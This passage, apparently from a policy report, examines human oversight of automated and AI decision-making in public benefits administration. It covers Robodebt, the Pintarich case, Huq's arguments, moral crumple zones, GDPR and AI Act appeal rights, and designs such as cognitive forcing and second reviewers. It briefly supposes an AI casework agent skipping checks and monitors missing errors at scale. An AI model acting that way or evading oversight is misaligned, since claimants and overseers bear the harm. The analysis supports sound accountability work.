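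The calculation assumes that the remaining ten can still do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, questioned that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than the routine work did, and they have had less practice. Bainbridge also noted that the first generation of monitors relied on skills they had learned by doing the job manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

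Later evidence supports her, though it comes from outside public offices. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automated aids turned off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument, and casework consists almost entirely of thinking tasks.

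Doctors may lose skill within months of starting to use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

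Nobody has measured the same thing among benefits caseworkers. They would probably lose knowledge that no manual contains, such as the fact that a certain employer always issues holiday pay in June. Officials learn this by reading payslips. If the agency no longer needs them to do so, nobody there will know about the June payments when the software gets them wrong.

### What counts as a decision when nobody decides

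In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told a Mr Pintarich by letter that he could settle his tax debt, including interest, by paying A$839,115 before the end of January. He borrowed money and paid. The office then demanded more interest and explained that the letter had been a mistake. An officer had entered some details into a template, and the computer had generated and issued the letter without the officer reading it.

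In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two to one that the office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only the outward expression. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must reflect how agencies now work, and that people must be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

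The majority's rule is worrying for anyone who deals with an automated agency. It let the tax office disown a letter that favoured the taxpayer, and it might leave someone who receives an unfavourable letter with a debt but no decision to challenge. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the EU Court counted even a score as a decision.

Parliaments can solve the narrow legal problem by statute. Australia's social security law allowed the head of the department to use computer programs to make decisions, and treated those decisions as the head's own. This kind of provision makes someone legally responsible for each decision but doesn't require anyone to consider it.

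Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This could allow automated decisions on a pension that depends on a date of birth, but it rules them out for judging whether a child is at risk. The Act also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated process would not have found. A separate rule for social benefits permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

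The German test, which bans automating discretionary decisions, would not necessarily have stopped something like Robodebt, because working out a benefit from fortnightly income is arithmetic and leaves no discretion. The scheme failed because it used the wrong income figure. The duty to consider what people report would have helped those who replied with details, but most people in the pilots never made contact. People therefore need a separate safeguard against automated decisions based on wrong facts.

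Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, accept full automation under strict conditions, including a clear legal basis that sets out the scope of the automation and the criteria for the decision. This requirement would have exposed income averaging, because the government would have had to write the assumption of equal earnings in every fortnight into a bill and defend it in parliament. The Royal Commission thought that such a change would certainly have met opposition there.

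The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work and open the business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that this committed it only to considering them. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

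Much will depend on how widely such a law defines automated decision-making. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a committee report, includes final decisions as well as recommendations, interim assessments and automated fact-finding that may influence the outcome. That definition would cover averaging even if an official signed every notice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, the law professor whose criticism of averaging was relied on by a tribunal member in 2018, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the more powerful structural reasons why governments build such systems.

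New York is unusual in addressing human review and staffing in the same statute, the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act. The version the governor signed in December 2024 allowed state agencies to use automated decision systems for public benefits, or where people's rights were at stake, only with continuing human review. Reviewers had to understand the system, be trained in it and have the authority to change its decisions. The Act also barred agencies from using AI in ways that led to employees being dismissed or displaced, losing hours or pay, or having their existing duties transferred to a machine.

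Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the Act. They kept protections for employees, but the remaining duties concerning AI systems were mainly to keep an inventory of them and to disclose tools used in employment decisions. The original Act promised more to benefit claimants. Job protection can still preserve some capacity, but it does not require an agency to replace staff who retire, and employees who stay may lose their skills if the software handles every case.

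### Agents that carry out the casework

The systems in Australia and Michigan followed rules that people had written. An AI agent instead receives a goal, chooses its next step, uses other software to carry it out, and continues from the result. Given the cleaner's claim, an agent could query the payroll register, find the €1,180, read the payslip, write to her employer, recalculate the allowance, draft the letter and release the payment.

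Such an agent might do better than Robodebt. The Australian department dropped the expensive step of asking employers for exact figures, which an agent could do cheaply in every case. But the agent could also decide that the payslip was clear enough and skip the question. Bovens and Zouridis describe discretion passing from officials to designers. When a language model works out the steps for each case, the designers have not chosen those steps either, so an auditor can no longer read the designers' rules to learn how the agency treats people.

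European governments' published projects are more modest than this. Nešpor and colleagues describe Estonia's Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on public websites that gives information and, increasingly, access to simple services. Poland is developing an assistant that helps people find the right form and understand a procedure. In August 2025 the British government announced plans to test agents that would help citizens with tasks such as filling in forms, and a wider launch could follow from late 2027. These tools mostly assist citizens rather than officials, and none is meant to take a contested benefit claim from intake to a binding decision.

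The same article's examples of fully automated decisions, such as Austrian tax assessments, come from the older kind of system. Denmark's property valuation shows where a person can take part. Statistical models compare a home with 10 to 15 similar ones that sold recently, adjust for features such as size and age, and calculate a value. Finally, staff review any exceptional features that the models missed.

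Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and distinguish an agent's access to data from its right to use tools and to act. These distinctions are useful because "on the loop" can describe very different arrangements. A monitor may have to approve a payment hold before the agent carries it out, may have an hour to cancel it, or may learn of it from a weekly chart. The first arrangement is the only one in which an official decides before the claimant loses any money.

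Ten monitors working seven hours each have 84 seconds per case if they supervise 3,000 cases a day. If the agent takes eight steps per case, they have about ten seconds per step. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, about 8 percent of cases, or some 230 a day, will contain at least one error. The monitors can't follow every step, so they have to rely on alarms, samples and totals. If an update makes the agent misread payslips and the monitors take two hours to notice, it will have handled more than 850 cases by then.

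The Danish arrangement works only if someone or something recognises that a home is exceptional. An agent that hands over difficult cases must also recognise which cases are difficult, and the cases mishandled in Australia and Michigan did not look difficult. A person had not answered a letter, and the software treated that as a reason to proceed. If an agent did the same, the person monitoring it would see a completed case.

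## Individual judgment, responsibility and the right to challenge

An AI agent that read every payslip correctly and asked every employer the right question would make fewer mistakes than most housing offices, and an official who reviewed its work might only add mistakes. A government could still want an official to decide, because a claimant may be owed a judgment on her own circumstances and a person who is accountable for the result. She also needs a way to challenge the decision, whether the official or the agent made it.

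### Cases outside the category

Suppose a city stops paying housing allowance to tenants who have been away from their flats for more than 60 days, because some people sublet. One tenant has spent 70 nights beside her son in a distant hospital. Her flat is empty and she still owes rent. Software that applies the rule to the correct facts in her file will stop her allowance, and no audit would count this as an error.

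An exception for hospital stays would not cover the next tenant if she had spent her 70 nights caring for her dying father in a village with no hospital. Designers can write exceptions only for situations they think of, and a model trained on old cases can use only the distinctions that somebody recorded. A person who knows why the city made the rule can see that it was not meant for either tenant.

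Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Adding data, such as the fact that a tenant's child is in hospital, makes a model sort people into smaller groups, but it still treats the tenant like anyone else with the same recorded features.

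The argument requires that the official hear about the hospital and have the legal power to make an exception, but not that officials be more accurate than software. If the statute ends the allowance after 60 days and has no hardship clause, she can only apply it as the software would. A caseworker who signs without reading the tenant's letter doesn't provide individual justice either.

Individual judgment also makes decisions less consistent. Two caseworkers may treat the two tenants differently, and people who explain themselves well will probably get more exceptions. Officials who are free to judge each case individually may still not do so. For example, Dutch officials once used their discretion to apply a stereotype, giving women smaller student grants on the grounds that women could sew.

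### Huq's case against a general right

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) begins with one case in which a person caught an automated error and another in which people did worse than the tool they replaced. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance because of a faulty automated background check, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. In Flint, Michigan, the city gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from the community. The people who then chose where to dig had a far lower hit rate.

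Huq, a law professor in Chicago, examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He finds none sufficient. On accuracy, he points out that human decisions suffer from mental shortcuts, unconscious bias and inconsistency. He cites a study of asylum rulings in which the relevant features of the case explained only about a third of the outcomes.

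Huq observes that officials often give no reasons for their decisions. A police officer may stop someone in the street without explaining why, and the US Supreme Court rejects most appeals without comment. Software also reflects reasons, because people chose its data, features and goal. Huq therefore thinks the dispute is less about whether a person takes part than about when. His argument is a good answer to the charge that automated decisions are arbitrary, but it doesn't help the tenant at the hospital, because the designers' reasons for the 60-day rule, though sound, don't apply to her.

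Huq addresses the complaint that statistics ignore the individual with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have guessed blue.

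The difference matters when an agency accuses someone of fraud. Suppose nine out of ten claimants with a large mismatch in their records have hidden income. Software that accuses all ten would accuse the honest claimant regardless of what she had done. A caseworker who reads her bank statements has evidence that would have looked different if she had hidden income. When agencies accuse people on statistics alone, being honest doesn't protect people from accusation, so they have less reason to be honest.

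Huq accepts this for findings about past conduct, but not for predictions, which make up most government uses of machine learning. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest and so cannot be the basis for an individual's right. This last argument overlooks that a woman whom the state wrongly calls a fraud has a complaint of her own. Michigan's unemployment agency recorded tens of thousands of such findings, which suggests that benefits offices can't treat them as a marginal exception. Still, her case shows only that the agency needs evidence about her in particular, and software might gather some of it.

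Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The tool would need sound training data and would have to meet the usual industry standards and the requirements of due process, privacy and equality. He also suggests that people on welfare might find an algorithmic interface less humiliating than an official. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

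In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) think that arguments starting from the flaws of human decision-makers overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. Huq could agree in many cases, because he excludes ethical questions from what machines should decide. But he bases that boundary partly on what machine learning could do in 2020. A language model can now write a fluent argument about whether the hospital tenant deserves an exception. If only an official may grant it, the reason must be that the official has the authority to make that judgment and can answer for it.

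The two arguments mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The table applies both to decisions like those described earlier.

| Decision | Need for individual judgment | Huq's case against a right to a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a pension from the age of 67 | Little, unless the law allows exceptions | Hardly relevant, since nothing has to be predicted |
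| Choosing which claims to check | Limited, because the check itself can consider the person | Applies fully; the remedy is a better model |
| Predicting whether a defendant will return to court | Some, where the judge knows facts the model lacks | Applies to the prediction |
| Finding that a claimant committed fraud | Strong, because intent depends on what she knew and meant | Weak, because the finding concerns past conduct and blame |
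| Granting an exception for hardship | Strongest | Does not apply, because the question is ethical |

Many decisions involve several rows of the table. A visa officer has to predict whether an applicant will go home on time, and may also have to judge whether attending her sister's funeral justifies the risk that she will overstay. A model could supply the prediction, but that would not settle whether to take the risk.

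### Who takes the blame

An official's name on a decision is supposed to ensure that somebody is responsible for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it, while the system's reputation is protected. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

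One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers reported the cause as "human error".

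Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but most of the causes of those mistakes lay outside the control room. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also made workers cut corners on valve tests to save time and money. The designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

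The caseworker with 200 files a day is in a similar position. Suppose a tenant loses her flat after a wrongful hold. The file shows the caseworker's name and when she clicked "confirm", but not that she had two minutes for the case or that her screen left out the line about holiday pay. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same shift of blame in medicine, where a chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the nurse whose job is to catch the error is blamed. Green argues that rules on human oversight encourage this, because they let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto front-line staff.

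The law can also tempt companies to make vague claims about human oversight. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. According to Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, the proposal did not cover systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what that person did. Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase to polluters' environmental claims.

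Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it and understood enough about what she was doing. With 200 files a day, the caseworker can properly check about 12. She can know what matters in those files and act on it, but she contributes only a click to each of the other 188, with no realistic chance of finding out if it is wrong.

She still bears some blame, because she could report that the caseload is impossible or refuse to confirm a hold that looks wrong even at a glance. But the manager who set the caseload and the director who chose the threshold of 0.6 had far more influence on the number of wrongful holds, and they could have known roughly how many to expect. A public body therefore also needs a superior who answers for those choices. If the rules identify only the person who signed, the agency can discipline her without changing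 the caseload.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a loss of choice affects people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. They had up to seven seconds to pick an action, and a support system greyed out unsafe ones, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

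Participants with one option also steered the drone more accurately than the others, and no other restriction improved accuracy. So the best decisions came from the design that left people the least to decide. They could still reject the one option, but participants across all groups rejected all the actions offered in under 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

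The participants were not trained operators, and nobody's rent depended on their choices. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. A caseworker who can click "confirm" or "override" but has no time to consider the choice may still feel responsible for it. Whether she would is an open question, because the participants with two options had a real alternative.

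Citizens seem to hold public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports this result from a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. However, participants assigned the organisation more responsibility when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had. An agency that buys its model might therefore escape some blame, even though it chose the model and decided how to use it.

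### Feeling fairly treated

Research cited in *Fair governance with humans and machines* links the perceived fairness of a procedure to whether people accept the government's authority and obey the law. In the paper's own experiment, people recruited online judged procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement without learning the outcome of any case. They rated a procedure fairest when an algorithm advised a person who had a large part in the decision, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. They rated decisions made by people without an algorithm in between, level with procedures in which a person had little control over the algorithm.

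That tie makes perceived fairness a doubtful safeguard, because it suggests that an agency could make a fully automated procedure look fairer by adding a reviewer with very little control. The participants also seem to have favoured a large human role because they expected it to make decisions more accurate, but the evidence on officials working with AI gives only limited support for that belief.

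People's views also depend on what they stand to lose. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a study in which 987 Americans chose between a public servant and an AI program for welfare decisions. The public servant took eight weeks. The program was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more claims. Among the 506 participants who answered from their own point of view, wrongful rejections affected the choice about twice as strongly as speed (coefficients of 0.40 and 0.19). About a fifth of them received welfare, and these recipients were more averse to the program than the others across all 36 combinations of speed and error.

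This part of the analysis is exploratory because the researchers did not register it in advance. Even so, a government that surveys the general public about faster benefit decisions will mostly hear from people who risk nothing if the program is wrong. Mengchen Dong, the study's lead author, warns policymakers in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* against treating the average opinion as the view of everyone affected.

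Not every experiment finds that people prefer human decision-makers. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for decisions about redistributing money, but they rated people's decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own gains and their ideas of fairness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2018 American experiment in which views also depended on the type of task. Participants judged algorithms and managers about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. If this also holds in government, claimants may accept a computer adding up their income but object to one judging their honesty.

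All these studies measure how people feel about a procedure, not whether it treats them fairly. An official with no power to release the cleaner's housing allowance may phone her and listen with sympathy, and she may feel heard but still lose money she was entitled to. Another claimant may feel cheated by a refusal that was correct and properly explained. To find out whether an agency treats people fairly, someone has to check whether it used the right facts, let them respond, and gave their response to a person who could change the result.

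### Explanation and review after the decision

A claimant who had no chance to respond before an automated decision may get one afterwards, through the GDPR's rights to have a person intervene, to give her view and to contest the decision. The text of Article 22(3) grants these rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent. In its SCHUFA judgment, however, the EU Court held that national laws authorising automated decisions, the relevant kind for a benefits office, must provide at least the same rights.

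Article 22(3) does not specify what a human reviewer must do. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the person affected. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticises the lack of a standard for judging the quality of such a review. A reviewer who rereads the same screen and confirms the hold may comply with the wording of Article 22(3).

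The right to contest is also of little use to someone who doesn't know what to contest. The EU Court dealt with this problem in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that rating. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Austrian courts asked the EU Court what this meant.

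The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and in plain terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against her right of access. The Court tied this explanation to Article 22(3) because people need it to give their view and contest the decision.

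For the cleaner, such an explanation might be: "With a June income of €940 instead of €1,180, your score would have been below 0.6." She would see at once that her holiday pay was the problem. Other explanations of this kind are less useful. If she read that her score would have been lower had she been ten years older, she would learn something about the model but have nothing to correct.

Claimants and experts also need different information. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes a dispute in Trelleborg, a Swedish town that automated decisions on social assistance. The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code, the town called it a trade secret, and an administrative court of appeal ruled that it was a public document. Few claimants could read the code, but a programmer could check it for a rule that had been coded wrongly and affected all of them.

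Like Article 22, the GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. The cleaner cannot rely on it if an official had real influence on the hold, so she first has to show that the official's review was nominal. Uber drivers did this in 2023. Biber reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated deactivations of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud as automated decisions. Uber had argued that its staff were involved, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

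Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap, because it also applies when a person decides on the basis of a system's output. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't entitle her to a new decision or a human reviewer, so for those she depends on the GDPR or national appeal rules.

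The most influential proposal for adapting appeals to software, *Technological Due Process* (2008) by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, predates both laws. It describes how programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Agencies normally make rules in public and then apply them to individuals at hearings. Citron argued that automation undermines both protections, because programmers change the rules without public debate and claimants get neither proper notice of the reasons for a decision nor a hearing that can examine the software.

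Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias and to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. The test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, weighs the claimant's interest and the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. Citron argued that courts applying this test should also count the safeguard's benefit to other people. Paying an expert to examine the software looks extravagant for one $300 claim, but if the expert finds a wrong rule, correcting it may help thousands of people.

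Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, likewise propose an individual right modelled on due process, to work alongside general regulation of AI. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. He argues that the law should foster human agency by other means instead of protecting human decisions as such. A right to contest seems to fit that aim, because it lets the claimant act for herself instead of only assuring her that a person will decide.

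An appeal helps only if the person who hears it has time to consider it. Nevada planned to use the AI-drafted rulings described earlier to cut the work on each unemployment appeal from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). A referee who disagrees with a draft has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could expose faults in the software, but they could also lead referees to sign drafts they disagree with because it is less trouble.

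### Few appeals, many successes

Appeals against Personal Independence Payment decisions show how much an appeal system can leave uncorrected. Human officials decide claims for this British disability benefit with the help of an assessor's report. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions reported that it had made about four million decisions since 2013, of which claimants had appealed about 10 percent and tribunals had overturned about 5 percent. Claimants won roughly three in four of the cases that reached a hearing around that time. This is higher than the success rate of about half implied by the Department's figures because many appeals ended before a hearing or were still waiting for one.

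Out of every 1,000 decisions, then, claimants appealed about 100 and tribunals overturned about 50. Nobody knows how many of the other 900 were wrong. If one in ten was, 90 errors were never appealed, and appeals corrected at most 36 percent of all errors (50 of at least 140). Appeals corrected most of the errors only if fewer than 50 of the 900, or less than 6 percent, were wrong.

The three-quarters success rate on appeal is not a reliable estimate of how many of the other decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and to persist until the hearing. Tribunals also hear claimants in person and see new evidence, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the official misjudged the evidence she had. And many of the 900 had received the award they asked for.

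A low appeal rate is poor evidence that the decisions were right. A British benefits claimant must ask the department to reconsider before she can go to a tribunal. Some people give up after the first refusal, and others don't appeal because they fear losing the part of the award they already have. Claimants may also never see the notice of an automated decision, as happened in Michigan.

A successful challenge also corrects only one decision unless the agency looks for others like it. Australian tribunal members rejected individual debts based on income averaging well before the government gave up the practice, but the department kept using the same calculation for people who had not appealed.

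## How to design oversight and test whether it works

Appeals help only the people who file them, so officials have to catch most errors before a decision goes out. An agency that relies on officials for this should find out what they need to do it and how many errors they catch.

### Four conditions an agency can check

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and set out four conditions a person must meet to do it. She must have an action available that would prevent the harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and what would stop it (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions). On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A caseworker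 who lacks any of those three cannot oversee the system effectively, and it would be unfair to blame her for the outcome.

Sterz and colleagues keep the conditions vague on purpose, because how much power or knowledge is enough depends on the task. An agency therefore has to decide what each one means in its own offices. For the cleaner's housing office, the checks might look like this:

| Condition | What the agency can check | A sign of failure |
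|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Have a caseworker release a test claim and see whether the payment would go out | Every release waits for a supervisor who never approves one |
| Access to information | Ask her why the system flagged a claim, and time how long she needs to find the payslip | She cannot open the payslip, or has two minutes for a ten-minute check |
| Freedom to act | Compare her work early and late in the day; ask staff in confidence whether managers discourage overrides | She catches errors in the morning and misses them in the afternoon |
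| Fitting intentions | Read the targets and bonus rules | Her bonus depends on how much money she holds back |

Most of these checks concern the agency rather than the software, but the AI Act gives providers the task of making overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias: the system's design and the context in which people use it.

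A measure that supports one condition can undermine another. Sterz and colleagues expect officials to pay closer attention when they must account for their decisions. But officials who must justify every override may leave wrong outputs in place.

Overseers' intentions also depend on whether the work seems worth doing. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. Late in the term they got a redesigned interface. Its filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and they valued being able to share cases with each other, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. The researchers conclude that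 an interface cannot fix this if overseers never learn what their interventions do. The sample is small, but caseworkers are in a similar position if nobody tells them what happened after an override.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The best-known way to make people think for themselves is a "cognitive forcing function", which interrupts the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. The system may delay its advice or show it only after the user has committed to an answer.

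Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of cases. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI advice with simple explanations | AI advice with forcing |
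|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions. Judging by the averages, this is because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, accuracy was 19 points higher with forcing than with simple explanations. On the three quarters the AI got right, it was about five points lower, at 67 percent compared with about 72 percent. The AI alone would have scored 75 percent overall.

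Forcing is therefore most useful when the system's errors do more harm than the errors people add. A housing office might use it only for recommendations to hold a payment, where a mistake can leave a tenant unable to pay rent.

The effect may not carry over to other work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric violence risk. In that study, three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among those who least enjoy demanding thought. However, the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists forcing among the few measures with positive results.

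The strictest version, in which an official decides every case before she sees any advice, takes the most staff time. She has to do all the work she would do without the system, so the agency saves little. The agency could instead require a decision before advice in a random tenth of cases. By comparing her first and final decisions in those cases, it could also measure how often the advice changes her mind, which it cannot learn from an ordinary case record.

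### Explanations and confidence scores

In five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it.

The cleaner's caseworker can check the recommendation in seconds if the screen shows the register's €1,180 next to a payslip with €940 in wages and €240 in holiday pay. If it says only "income discrepancy contributed strongly to this score", she still has to find the discrepancy and work out what caused it. Many common explanations are like this. The 2026 review reports that explanations listing the features behind an output, or giving similar examples, had no effect on how appropriately people relied on AI.

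Simple explanations can also do harm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate.

The EDPS also wants systems to show a confidence level for each output. However, the 2026 review found no effect from showing people the AI's uncertainty, and Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. Confidence scores may be more useful to an agency for deciding which cases an official should see.

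### Sending uncertain cases to people

Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction as one way to divide decisions between an AI system and a person. The system gives a set of answers, rather than a single one, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Suppose a housing claim can end in full payment, reduced payment, a hold or a refusal. If the set contains only "full payment", the system decides. If it contains "reduced payment" and "hold", a caseworker chooses between them. For certain tasks, the combined decisions were more accurate when people chose only from such a set.

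The 95 percent guarantee is an average, so the set can miss the right answer in about 50 of 1,000 claims. Some of those sets may contain a single wrong answer, which then takes effect without human review. The guarantee also assumes that new claims resemble the ones used to set up the system. If the payroll register starts to include holiday pay, the system can produce a single wrong answer for every cleaner who receives it. An agency would therefore need to check a random sample of the single-answer cases and have a legal basis for deciding them automatically.

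Restricting the options also affects the person who chooses. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had less influence on the crash. The researchers consider this less of a problem if an agency uses oversight only to improve performance, but they advise designers to preserve real choice if oversight is meant to prevent unethical outcomes. In the housing office, a "none of these" button would at least let a caseworker reject a set of options that lacks the right answer.

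Another approach is to give the official and the system separate parts of the task. For example, the software could collect the documents and do the arithmetic, while the caseworker decides whether a man who often stays overnight counts as a partner. She then has no machine recommendation on that question to defer to. Vaccaro and colleagues' two analyses provide favourable but inconclusive evidence for this approach. Green also considers tools that support officials' reasoning, instead of making specific recommendations, promising. To divide the task this way, the agency has to redesign the job. It also still has to check the software's part, since a wrong income figure would mislead even a careful caseworker.

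### A second reviewer

The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, working either after the first or in parallel. In a parallel review, neither reviewer knows what the other decided, so neither judgment influences the other.

Whether a second reviewer makes decisions more accurate depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose the system is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and each reviewer corrects 30 percent of its errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of its right outputs. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows:

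| Rule | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| Two reviewers; either can override | 51 | 88 | 86.3% |
| Two reviewers; both must agree to override | 9 | 2 | 90.7% |

If either reviewer can override, they correct more errors but introduce even more new ones. If both must agree to an override, accuracy rises slightly, but 91 of the 100 errors remain. An agency that sends only overrides to a second official is requiring both to agree, perhaps without realising that this also blocks most of the corrections.

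A third official could decide the cases in which the two disagree. In the example, there would be about 128 such cases, and the system would have made an error in a third of them, compared with a tenth of all claims. The third official would therefore spend her time on cases where errors are more common. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that if the aim is better judgment, the law should add a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgments.

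All this at least doubles the staff time. The gains will be smaller in practice, because two caseworkers who see the same incomplete information on screen tend to make the same mistakes.

### Time and training

At 11.5 minutes per claim, a caseworker needs about 27 working days to read and properly check 1,000 claims. An agency can protect that time by capping daily files, but then it needs more staff or must send fewer cases for review. The EDPS recommends giving officials enough time for review but does not estimate how many more errors they would catch.

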